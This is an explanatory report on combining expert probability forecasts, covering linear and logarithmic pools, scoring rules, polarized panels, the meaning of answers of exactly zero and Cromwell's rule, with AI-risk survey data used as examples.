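# Combining expert forecasts when experts are split into camps and some answer exactly zero

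## Why can the same set of forecasts give such different pooled numbers?

Forecast aggregation, also called opinion pooling, combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a meteorologist who must advise the governor of Florida about a hurricane and whose weather models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 35%, the median is 25%, and the logarithmic pool, a rule explained below, gives 31%. The choice of rule makes some difference here, but all three results are high enough that the governor should take the storm seriously.

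Now suppose that ten people forecast some other event, and that their answers, in percent, are

0, 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 10, 20, 30 and 50.

Later sections reuse these invented answers as the example panel. The ten answers add up to 111.21, so their mean is 11.1%. Their median is 0.55%, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, 0.1% and 1%. Their logarithmic pool is exactly 0%. Depending on the rule, the panel's forecast is a chance of about one in nine, about one in 180, or zero.

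The pooled numbers differ because each method responds differently to the same answers. The four highest answers supply 110 of the 111.21 points in the sum, so the mean would only drop from 11.1% to 11.0% if the other six people had all answered zero. The median depends on the two middle answers, so the person at 50% could switch to 99% without changing it. The logarithmic pool is 0% because two people answered zero, and it would stay there if the other eight answered anything short of 100%.

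Real panels can have the same features. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a survey question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Probability, odds and log odds

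In this report, probabilities model states of opinion, which is one of the uses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. On this subjective reading, as the philosopher Michael Titelbaum explains it, a person who states a probability expresses a degree of confidence in a proposition. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that can happen only once is therefore reporting how confident they are that it will happen, not how often it happens in repeated trials.

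A probability p can also be written as odds, p/(1 − p), which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The log odds are the logarithm of the odds. The figures here use natural logarithms, but any base would give the same pooled results.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 0.01/0.99 = 1/99 | −4.60 |
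| 0.01% | 0.0001/0.9999 = 1/9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0% | 0/1 = 0 | minus infinity |

When a probability is small, dividing it by ten lowers its log odds by about 2.3. One in a million has log odds of −13.8, and one in a trillion has −27.6. Zero is at minus infinity, so any positive probability below 50%, however small, is infinitely far from zero but only a finite distance from 50%. Probabilities above 50% mirror those below it, with 90% at +2.20 and 100% at plus infinity.

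Log odds are useful because they measure evidence in constant units. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that comes up positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten. For a patient who started at 0.1%, the odds rise from 1/999 to 10/999 and the probability rises to about 1%. For a patient who started at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 10 and the probability rises to 91%. The first patient's probability rises by less than one percentage point and the second's by 41, but the log odds rise by 2.3 for both because they received the same evidence.

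### Pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The common rules fall into four families.

- The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, with weights if the analyst trusts some forecasters more than others; the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone.
- The logarithmic pool is the mean of the log odds, again with weights if the analyst wants them, turned back into a probability; for a yes/no event this equals the geometric mean of the odds.
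- The median is the middle answer, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports for its expert panel, and its relative the trimmed mean is the mean of the answers left after the analyst removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest.
- An extremized pool starts from the result of another rule and moves it further from a starting point, usually 50%, by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1.

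The third result for the example panel follows from these definitions. Eight of the ten log odds are finite and two are minus infinity, so their mean is minus infinity, which corresponds to a probability of 0%. Neyman defines the logarithmic pool only for forecasts that give every outcome some probability, so the 0% is strictly the limit that the pool approaches as the two lowest answers shrink toward zero. If one panelist had answered 100%, the pool would have no value even as a limit. Plus infinity and minus infinity have no sum, and the calculation ends in 0/0, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out for two sources in *Every pooling rule has its world*.

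The linear pool depends on differences between probabilities, and the logarithmic pool depends on ratios between odds. The two pools nearly agree when two forecasts are close by both measures. Their results differ more and more as one forecast, already small, keeps shrinking by large factors, because the difference in percentage points hardly changes while the ratio of odds changes greatly. A forecast of zero is the extreme case. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that favors the linear pool, uses the example of one expert at 10% and another at 1%. The table below keeps the first expert at 10% and varies the second.

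| Second forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Linear divided by logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% | 15 |
| 0.0001% | 5.00005% | 0.033% | 150 |
| 0% | 5% | 0% | no finite value |

From the third row on, the linear pool barely changes, while the logarithmic pool keeps falling by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) for every tenfold cut in the second forecast. On a panel of two, one sufficiently small forecast is therefore enough to create a hundredfold gap between the pooled numbers, even if neither forecaster answers zero.

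Pooling rules disagree partly because they calculate different things. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues get 0.55 from the mean, 0.57 from the logarithmic pool, 0.63 from multiplying the odds, and 0.86 from a formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs. The last formula is correct if the two numbers are for separate events, but not if they are two opinions about one event. A list of ten percentages isn't enough to choose the right formula, because the choice depends, as Tammet and colleagues point out, on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related.

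### Calibration and scores

A single outcome is a poor measure of a pooling rule's accuracy, because a forecast of 10% is not proved wrong when the event happens. With many forecasts, an analyst can check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance happen, about 30% of those she gives 30%, and so on. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked this for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain came more often when the forecast was higher, but it came only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

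Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy. Scores measure both calibration and this ability to distinguish between days, by rewarding forecasts close to 0 or 1 only when the outcomes match.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is 1% and the event happens, the score is (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801, close to the maximum of 1. Brier's own version adds the squared error for the probability that the event does not happen, so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 1.9602 here.

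The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For the same 1% forecast, that logarithm is ln(0.01) = −4.61, a penalty of 4.61. (Neyman keeps the minus signs of both scores, so that higher is better in his formulas.)

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real belief. Not every plausible score has this property. Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%, and her payment equals the probability she gave to the actual weather. Neyman calculates that she earns 0.54 on average if she reports her real beliefs and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun. Under the Brier score for whether it will be sunny, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports her real 70% and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

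The Brier and log scores differ sharply for very small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.01% instead of 1% adds only 0.02 to the Brier score but doubles the log penalty to 9.21. Lowering the same forecast from 0.01% to zero adds another 0.0002 to the Brier score but makes the log penalty infinite, and no later run of good forecasts can make up for that. An analyst who scores a tournament with the Brier score will therefore see almost no difference between a forecaster who gave 1% to the rare events that happened and one who gave them zero.

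### Panels with two camps

A panel is polarized when its answers form two clusters with few answers in between. The example panel roughly fits this description, with six people at 1% or below and four at 10% or above. The split is hard to see on an ordinary percentage axis. If the axis is 100 millimeters long, the six lowest answers fall within the first millimeter and the other four are scattered between 10 and 50 millimeters, which looks like a single group with a long tail or a consensus near zero plus a few outliers.

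On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios span equal distances. (For small probabilities it hardly matters whether the axis shows the logarithm of the probability or the log odds.) The four high answers are now closer together, because 10% to 50% is 2.2 units of log odds, slightly less than the step from 0.1% to 1%. The low answers spread out, and people within the first millimeter of the ordinary scale turn out to disagree with one another by factors of ten and a hundred. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes the ordinary scale as compressed at its two ends. On the logarithmic axis, the panelist at 1% is about as far from the people at 0.1% as from the person at 10%, so counting that answer with the low camp is partly a matter of choice.

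*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a real panel with two camps, assembled in 2023. It consisted of eleven people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned about it. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the skeptics' answers ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, with a median of 0.12%, and the concerned participants' answers ranged from 2.4% to 55%, with a median of 20%, so the two ranges almost touched. All eleven skeptics would fall within the first two points of a percentage axis, but a logarithmic axis shows that the two medians are more than a hundredfold apart and that the skeptics' highest answer is 20,000 times their lowest. Because the organizers picked people for their disagreement, the even split doesn't show how common either view is.

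Camps can also show up in people's reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters come from correlations between the statements people agreed with, so they make it plausible that the probabilities have two humps, but don't show that they do. Discussion doesn't reliably merge the camps. In a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) had four months and an incentive to persuade each other, but neither side moved the other much.

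The logarithmic axis has weaknesses too. It gives the step from 0.001% to 0.01% as much room as the step from 1% to 10%, even though someone who types an extra zero after the decimal point may not have thought about it for long. It also has no position for an answer of exactly zero. Kauk plots the AI researchers' answers on a logarithmic scale and places every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom edge, so answers of 0.1% and zero appear on the same line.

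## What do people mean when they answer exactly zero?

An answer of zero pulls the logarithmic pool down to 0%, so it matters what the person meant by it. The two people who answered zero on the example panel may have quite different opinions, or no opinion at all. There are four main things a zero could mean.

- The person believes that the event cannot happen. The zero is then an accurate report, and the analyst must decide whether such certainty can be justified, which the next section takes up, and how much one person's certainty should count.
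- The person has a tiny positive probability in mind and rounds it down. The analyst then knows roughly how high the probability could be, but not what it is.
- The answer form does not accept the number that the person wants to give. The analyst again knows only an upper limit, but it is the same for everyone and the form itself supplies it.
- The person rejects the question and enters zero because the form demands a number. The zero then contains no probability, and the analyst should treat it as a missing answer.

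Rounding and restrictive forms produce censored data, meaning values known only to lie in some range. Laboratories have the same problem when an instrument can't detect a pollutant below a certain concentration. A careful chemist records such a sample as "below the detection limit" rather than as free of the pollutant.

Some zeros are also mistakes. Participants in a tournament on existential risk later recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent. People who answer so carelessly can also enter a zero they don't mean.

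### Clues in the form and in a person's other answers

Survey instructions can narrow what an answer of 0% might mean. Respondents to the survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) read that an event is 0% likely if it is certain never to occur, so anyone who understood this and still entered 0% was claiming certainty. Without that instruction, a respondent may well regard 0% as the ordinary way to write "practically no chance".

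The precision of the form also affects how many people answer zero. In the geopolitical forecasting data used in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), 2,365 people gave probabilities for 166 events to two decimal places. The smallest positive answer was 0.01, or 1%, so someone who believed 0.3% had to choose between 0% and 1%. If the example panel had used this form, the answers of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.1% would have become zeros, giving the panel five zeros instead of two. The mean would have stayed at 11.1% and the median would have fallen only from 0.55% to 0.5%, so an analyst who looked only at those two numbers would not notice the difference.

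A forecasting platform can also set a floor and refuse anything lower, so the data contain no zeros. With a floor of 1%, someone who thinks the event is impossible, someone who puts it at one in a million and someone who puts it at exactly 1% all appear as 1%. The logarithmic pool is then positive, but its value depends partly on the floor the platform's designers chose. The example panel's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the pool is 3.9% with a floor of 1% and 1.3% with a floor of 0.1%.

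A forecaster's other answers are often the best evidence of whether a zero was rounded. If someone has answered forty questions and always used multiples of five, a zero probably means anything below about 2.5%. If another forecaster has entered 0.003% elsewhere, rounding to whole numbers can't explain the zero, and it becomes more likely that they believe the event is impossible or has a tiny probability. Other round numbers are also ambiguous. An answer of 100% may be 98% rounded up, and 50% may mean that the chances are even or that the person has no idea.

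Refusals are harder to detect. If a form lets people skip a question, many who object to it will presumably leave it blank, so the remaining zeros are more likely to be real estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. According to its methods *FAQ*, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question. Few people refused by leaving a blank, but these figures can't show how many objected to a question and typed zero.

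Experts who decline to give a probability can still tell us something about it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has declined to give a probability that AI will cause human extinction, but he has said that it is less likely than extinction by an asteroid. Unlike a blank answer, this comparison puts an upper limit on his probability, and it doesn't commit him to zero.

### How common zeros are

The best public counts of zeros come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters failed to persuade each other. The tournament had 169 participants, and its data contain the following zeros for the probability of human extinction by 2100.

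| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Zeros | Share of zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 3.2% | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 4.3% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 6.2% | 8 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 159 | 9 | 5.7% | 6 |

Zeros were rare, but the logarithmic pool of all the answers would still be 0% in every row. The zeros came mostly from superforecasters. On the AI question, about 7% of the 88 superforecasters gave a zero, compared with about 1% of the other participants. This comparison is rough because there were only seven zeros in total.

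The form cannot have forced participants to answer zero, because it accepted extremely small numbers. The lowest positive forecast was about one in 100 billion for AI extinction and one in a trillion for nuclear extinction. At least one participant does seem to have meant something like "impossible". A teammate recalled a man who argued that an existential catastrophe could not happen unless God decided to end the world. But rounding more plausibly explains most of the zeros, especially those for natural causes. Few people who join a tournament on existential risk can believe that a large asteroid could never hit the Earth, although some may believe that no impact would kill everyone.

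Habit may also contribute. Forecasters who learned under the Brier score have had little reason to distinguish 0.01% from zero. This might explain why superforecasters gave more zeros than the specialists, but it is a guess, and the counts are too small to test it.

For AI researchers the evidence is less direct. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) charts every respondent's answer to a question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Respondents divided their probability among five kinds of future, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for the worst kind was 5%. This format can produce zeros in another way, because someone who fills in the better categories first may reach 100% before the last one without having considered whether an extremely bad future is possible.

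Kauk's figures come from a direct question and give a rough lower bound on how many researchers answered zero. The middle 90% of answers started at 0%, so at least 5% of the 1,321 researchers, or about 66, answered zero, unless that 0% was rounded. The share is similar to that in the XPT, a months-long tournament, although these researchers spent only minutes on the survey.

### Percentages, odds and the public

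If many zeros stand for tiny probabilities, the obvious remedy is to ask in a way that makes tiny probabilities easier to express. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with several hundred members of the public. According to Williams, who helped write up the tournament's results, they were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the experiment in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

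The respondents first answered in percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the medians of the superforecasters and the specialists. The institute then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their actual probabilities, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

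Some retellings attach the figure of 1 in 30 million to extinction from any cause. Karger's version is the coherent one, because extinction by AI is one way of going extinct and nobody should think it more likely than extinction from all causes together. A group whose members all follow that rule can't have a higher median for AI.

The first median fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In log odds, the fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million is 13.6 units, compared with 2.2 units between 10% and 50%. One in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, which rounds to zero on any form that takes percentages to two decimal places. The same respondent could therefore appear at 5% in one dataset and at 0% in another, depending on the question and the form.

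This instability fits an older observation that people usually ignore unlikely events, as though their probability were 0%, but overrate them when asked to stop and think. Morris (2023) explains this for the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. A survey question about extinction is a request to stop and think, so it may produce answers that are too high. The list of rare events may then have corrected this error or introduced a new one.

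The experiment doesn't show which is right, because it changed several things at once. The second question had a new format and came with examples. It also repeated the first question, and respondents who are asked the same thing again with a list of tiny probabilities may conclude that their first answer was too high.

The institute ran a follow-up with the lowest examples removed from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or that they may be trying to say the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answer means something like "at the bottom of whatever scale you give me". The bottom of a percentage scale is zero, so some exact zeros may mean the same thing.

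Readers debated the roles of format and examples in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One expected the effect to persist with very few examples, because people encounter odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and the equivalent "1 in a thousand" sounds high. Another thought the examples accounted for most of the effect and suggested a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as death by lightning at 0.0003%. The other would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. Low answers only in the first group would implicate the examples, while low answers only in the second would implicate the format.

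It is also unclear how far experts would move. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the method on specialists or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the same discussion, expected them to shift less than the public, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but their shift could still be enormous. As a reader replied, superforecasters might drop by a factor of a thousand and specialists by ten thousand, and both would still have shifted less than the public. The tournament's final medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. Those drops would take them to 0.00038% and 0.0003%, and the well-known gap between the two groups would nearly disappear.

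### Does "5%" stand for something much smaller?

The experiment also raises a doubt about AI Impacts' surveys. In 2023 the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Perhaps many researchers meant a far smaller number and wrote 5% because it was the first small percentage that came to mind.

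AI Impacts replies that rounding can't produce this result. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would choose 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities, or if they were sincere and the 5% answers were not. AI Impacts also notes that the huge drop has appeared only once, in one sample of the public, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

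These arguments work well against rounding, but less well against the possibility that people use percentages as loose words for "low". Karger gives the example of a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Rounding would not turn a tiny probability into 15%, but someone who wants to sound reassuring may still choose that number.

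AI Impacts also argues that if reflection and familiarity with other rare events lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI should give lower answers than the rest. In fact, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This is real evidence, though not conclusive, since people who find the risk alarming are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

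AI Impacts acknowledges in its FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. It adds, correctly, that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. But the result of a logarithmic pool depends heavily on whether those answers stand for 0%, 0.0001% or 1%, so a survey precise enough for the median or mean can be too coarse for the logarithmic pool.

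### Asking for very small probabilities

Researchers can test which questions produce better answers by asking about events with known frequencies. Karger tried this with Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that the chance of a person in the US dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the one in 50,000 that he gave as correct. The lightning example raised her estimate by a factor of at least 14 and made it more accurate. A single guess is weak evidence, but it shows that a reference event doesn't always move answers toward zero.

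Karger also described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on forecasts of low and middling probabilities. In September 2024 it had data from only a few hundred people. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but he did not yet know whether the result would hold up. Even a clear result would not settle how to ask about human extinction by AI, which, unlike death by lightning, has no base rate (a known frequency in past data). He suggested approaching the hard cases in steps, for example by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning fifty years from now, when today's rate will still be relevant but less reliable.

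Other proposals would make a zero easier to interpret. Morris suggests asking forecasters only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The institute also planned to check whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probability. A reader of Morris's post proposed asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a more exact figure. Someone who had been rounding down could then answer one in a million or one in a billion, while someone who believed the event impossible would reject every range, and the analyst could ask why.

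## Can a probability of exactly zero be right?

Someone who rejects every range, however low, is claiming that the event cannot happen. The statistician Dennis Lindley thought that nobody should give an event probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page by a Cambridge University program on risk, gives this rule from one of his books.

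Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell. In August 1650 Cromwell wanted the Church of Scotland to stop supporting Charles II. The church's leaders were sure they were acting on the Word of God, and Cromwell wrote to ask them to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

### Why a zero can't move

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, argues for the rule from Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, a person's probability for a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to their prior, which is the probability they gave the hypothesis beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. If the prior is zero, the probability after seeing the evidence is also zero, whatever the evidence.

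The odds form of Bayes' theorem leads to the same conclusion. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that odds of 0 to 1 stay at 0 to 1 after multiplication by any finite likelihood ratio. If the evidence could not have occurred unless the hypothesis were true, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the calculation ends in 0/0. Bayes' theorem therefore gives no updated probability to a person who assigned an event zero and then sees it happen.

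In his best-known illustration, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley advised leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If the probability were zero, even "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese" would not change it.

Someone who starts at one in a million can still be persuaded by strong evidence. Suppose the samples are a million times more probable if the moon is cheese than if it is rock. The odds rise from 1/999,999 to almost exactly 1, so the probability rises to about 50%. Someone who started at zero stays there, so the gap between the two people grows from a ten-thousandth of a percentage point before the astronauts left to about 50 points. A second batch of equally strong and independent evidence would bring the first person's odds to about a million to one in favor of cheese.

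Real people are not stuck in this way. Someone who wrote 0% on a survey would change their mind if they saw the cheese, so they were open to evidence all along and the zero misstated their opinion. Lindley allowed scientists to work with simplified models that rule some possibilities out, as long as they are prepared to abandon the model when the data look wrong. A forecaster who means zero only as a provisional simplification of this kind should report a small positive number instead.

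A forecast that looks moderate can also depend on a probability of zero, which an analyst won't find by searching a dataset for answers of 0%. In one of Lindley's examples, a scientist is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, she still gives a 50% probability that the next digit is a one, because she gave no probability to any other kind of sequence. If she had allowed for every possible bias, she would by now expect another zero. But she would still keep answering about 50% for a strictly alternating sequence, because half its digits are ones, even when the pattern was obvious to anyone else.

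### When shared evidence brings people together

A probability of zero can also prevent two people from settling a disagreement. Lindley expected two scientists who follow Cromwell's rule to agree eventually, given suitable data. But if one gives the other's hypothesis a probability of zero, no experimental result will change that scientist's mind.

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose two people watch the same endless series of observations, update by Bayes' theorem, and agree on which events have probability zero, including events that concern the whole series. Each can then be certain that their forecasts will converge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink toward zero.

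A coin example shows why the condition has to cover the whole series. Ann is certain that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and Bea is certain that the chance is 60%. Both give a positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails. But Ann gives zero probability to the share of heads settling at 60% in the long run, and Bea gives zero to it settling at 50%. Even after they watched a million tosses together, Ann would still answer 50% for the next one and Bea 60%.

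Now suppose Ann gives the 50% coin a probability of 99% and the 60% coin 1%, and Bea does the reverse. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% coin by 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ann's probability for the 60% coin has risen from 1% to 7%. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, her odds are more than five million to one in its favor, and her forecast for the next toss is practically the same as Bea's.

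Agreement about what is impossible can be enough for forecasters to converge, but they may need a lot of evidence. The theorem assumes a long run of shared observations and puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Forecasters of a unique event have much less evidence, and they may disagree about what each piece implies. Zeros can't be the main reason the two sides in the XPT barely changed each other's forecasts, because so few participants gave them.

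### Regularity and its critics

Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the requirement that every possibility have a positive probability. Lindley required this only for quantities that can take a finite number of values. For continuous quantities, such as a length, he required only that every range of values have a positive probability.

David Lewis went further in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). He held that a reasonable person's initial opinions give everything possible a probability above zero. His reason was much like Lindley's, that no evidence could ever change a probability of zero.

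When there are infinitely many possibilities, an event of probability zero could still happen. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. It could come up heads every time, since that sequence is no less possible than any other. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, the chance of twenty is about one in a million, and the chance of endless heads must be smaller than the chance of any finite run. Among ordinary numbers, the only probability that small is zero.

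Lewis avoided this problem by allowing infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end. Mathematicians have had a rigorous theory of them since the 1960s. An endless run of heads could then have an infinitesimal probability and still count as possible.

Timothy Williamson argued in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007) that infinitesimals don't help. Suppose x is the probability that a fair coin tossed forever lands heads every time. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, and heads on every later toss. The tosses are independent, so x is half the probability that every toss from the second onward lands heads. But the series starting with the second toss is exactly like the full series, only a moment later, so its probability of being all heads should also be x. This gives x = x/2, and the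 only solution is zero, even with infinitesimals allowed.

The weakest step is the claim that the two series must have the same probability. Ruth Weintraub and other critics deny it because every toss from the second onward can land heads even if the first lands tails, so one event properly contains the other. A defender of infinitesimals can say that the larger event is exactly twice as probable. But the probability then depends on where one starts counting, even though nothing physical distinguishes the two series.

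Alan Hájek raises a more general doubt by describing an arms race in which defenders of regularity add new kinds of numbers to use as probabilities, and critics respond with a larger set of possibilities for which even those numbers are not enough. Kenny Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), questions whether this race is worthwhile. The theory can still distinguish two events that both have probability zero, because one contains outcomes and the other contains none. He also thinks infinitesimals introduce far more distinctions than anyone's actual opinions could have.

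These objections count against regularity as a universal law, but they hardly affect a forecast of whether a war will start by 2030. They all depend on dividing probability among infinitely many outcomes, so that each outcome's share vanishes. A yes/no question, the simplest case of Lindley's rule, has only two outcomes, and the mathematics doesn't require either to have probability zero. Replacing zero with an infinitesimal would not fix a logarithmic pool, because one infinitesimal forecast among ordinary ones would still make the pooled probability smaller than any positive percentage.

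### Is logic exempt?

Lindley exempted logic from his rule. An accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of pi, and the other nine digits then have probability zero. Arbital notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts.

They have a reasonable case. People make mistakes in mathematics, so whoever calculates the digit can't be completely sure the result is right. Before doing the calculation, anyone sensible would give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, even though logic has already fixed the answer.

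The standard rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so someone who gives a theorem only 99.9% breaks them. She would consider 99.9 cents a fair price for a promise to pay a dollar if the theorem is true, and selling the promise at that price would guarantee her a loss of a tenth of a cent. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed loosening the rules for people who have not yet worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. His proposal seems right as a description of human beings, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the standard rules attractive.

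Forecasters are rarely asked about events that are logically impossible. A badly written question might ask whether one candidate will win 60% of the vote while another wins 50%. Zero is the correct answer to the question as written, but a careful forecaster might still wonder whether she has misread it. Most zeros rest on reasoning about the world, which leaves much more room for error.

### A calculation may be unsound

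A scientific report may conclude that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, or that it is impossible. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound. The probability that a reader needs is then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

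The report gives only the first term on the right, P(X given A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The last two terms then multiply to one in a million. A reader who accepts these numbers should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. The table applies the same two assumptions to other estimates.

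| Report's estimate | Estimate after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.0011% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 1 in a million |
| 0 | about 1 in a million |

The correction barely changes ordinary probabilities but overwhelms tiny ones, so in the last three rows the probability the report calculated no longer matters. The fourth row resembles a real claim. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster.

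Arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. An error of theory led Lord Kelvin to put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. As an example of calculation errors, hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives may depend on it.

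Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The analysis did have a flaw: it relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

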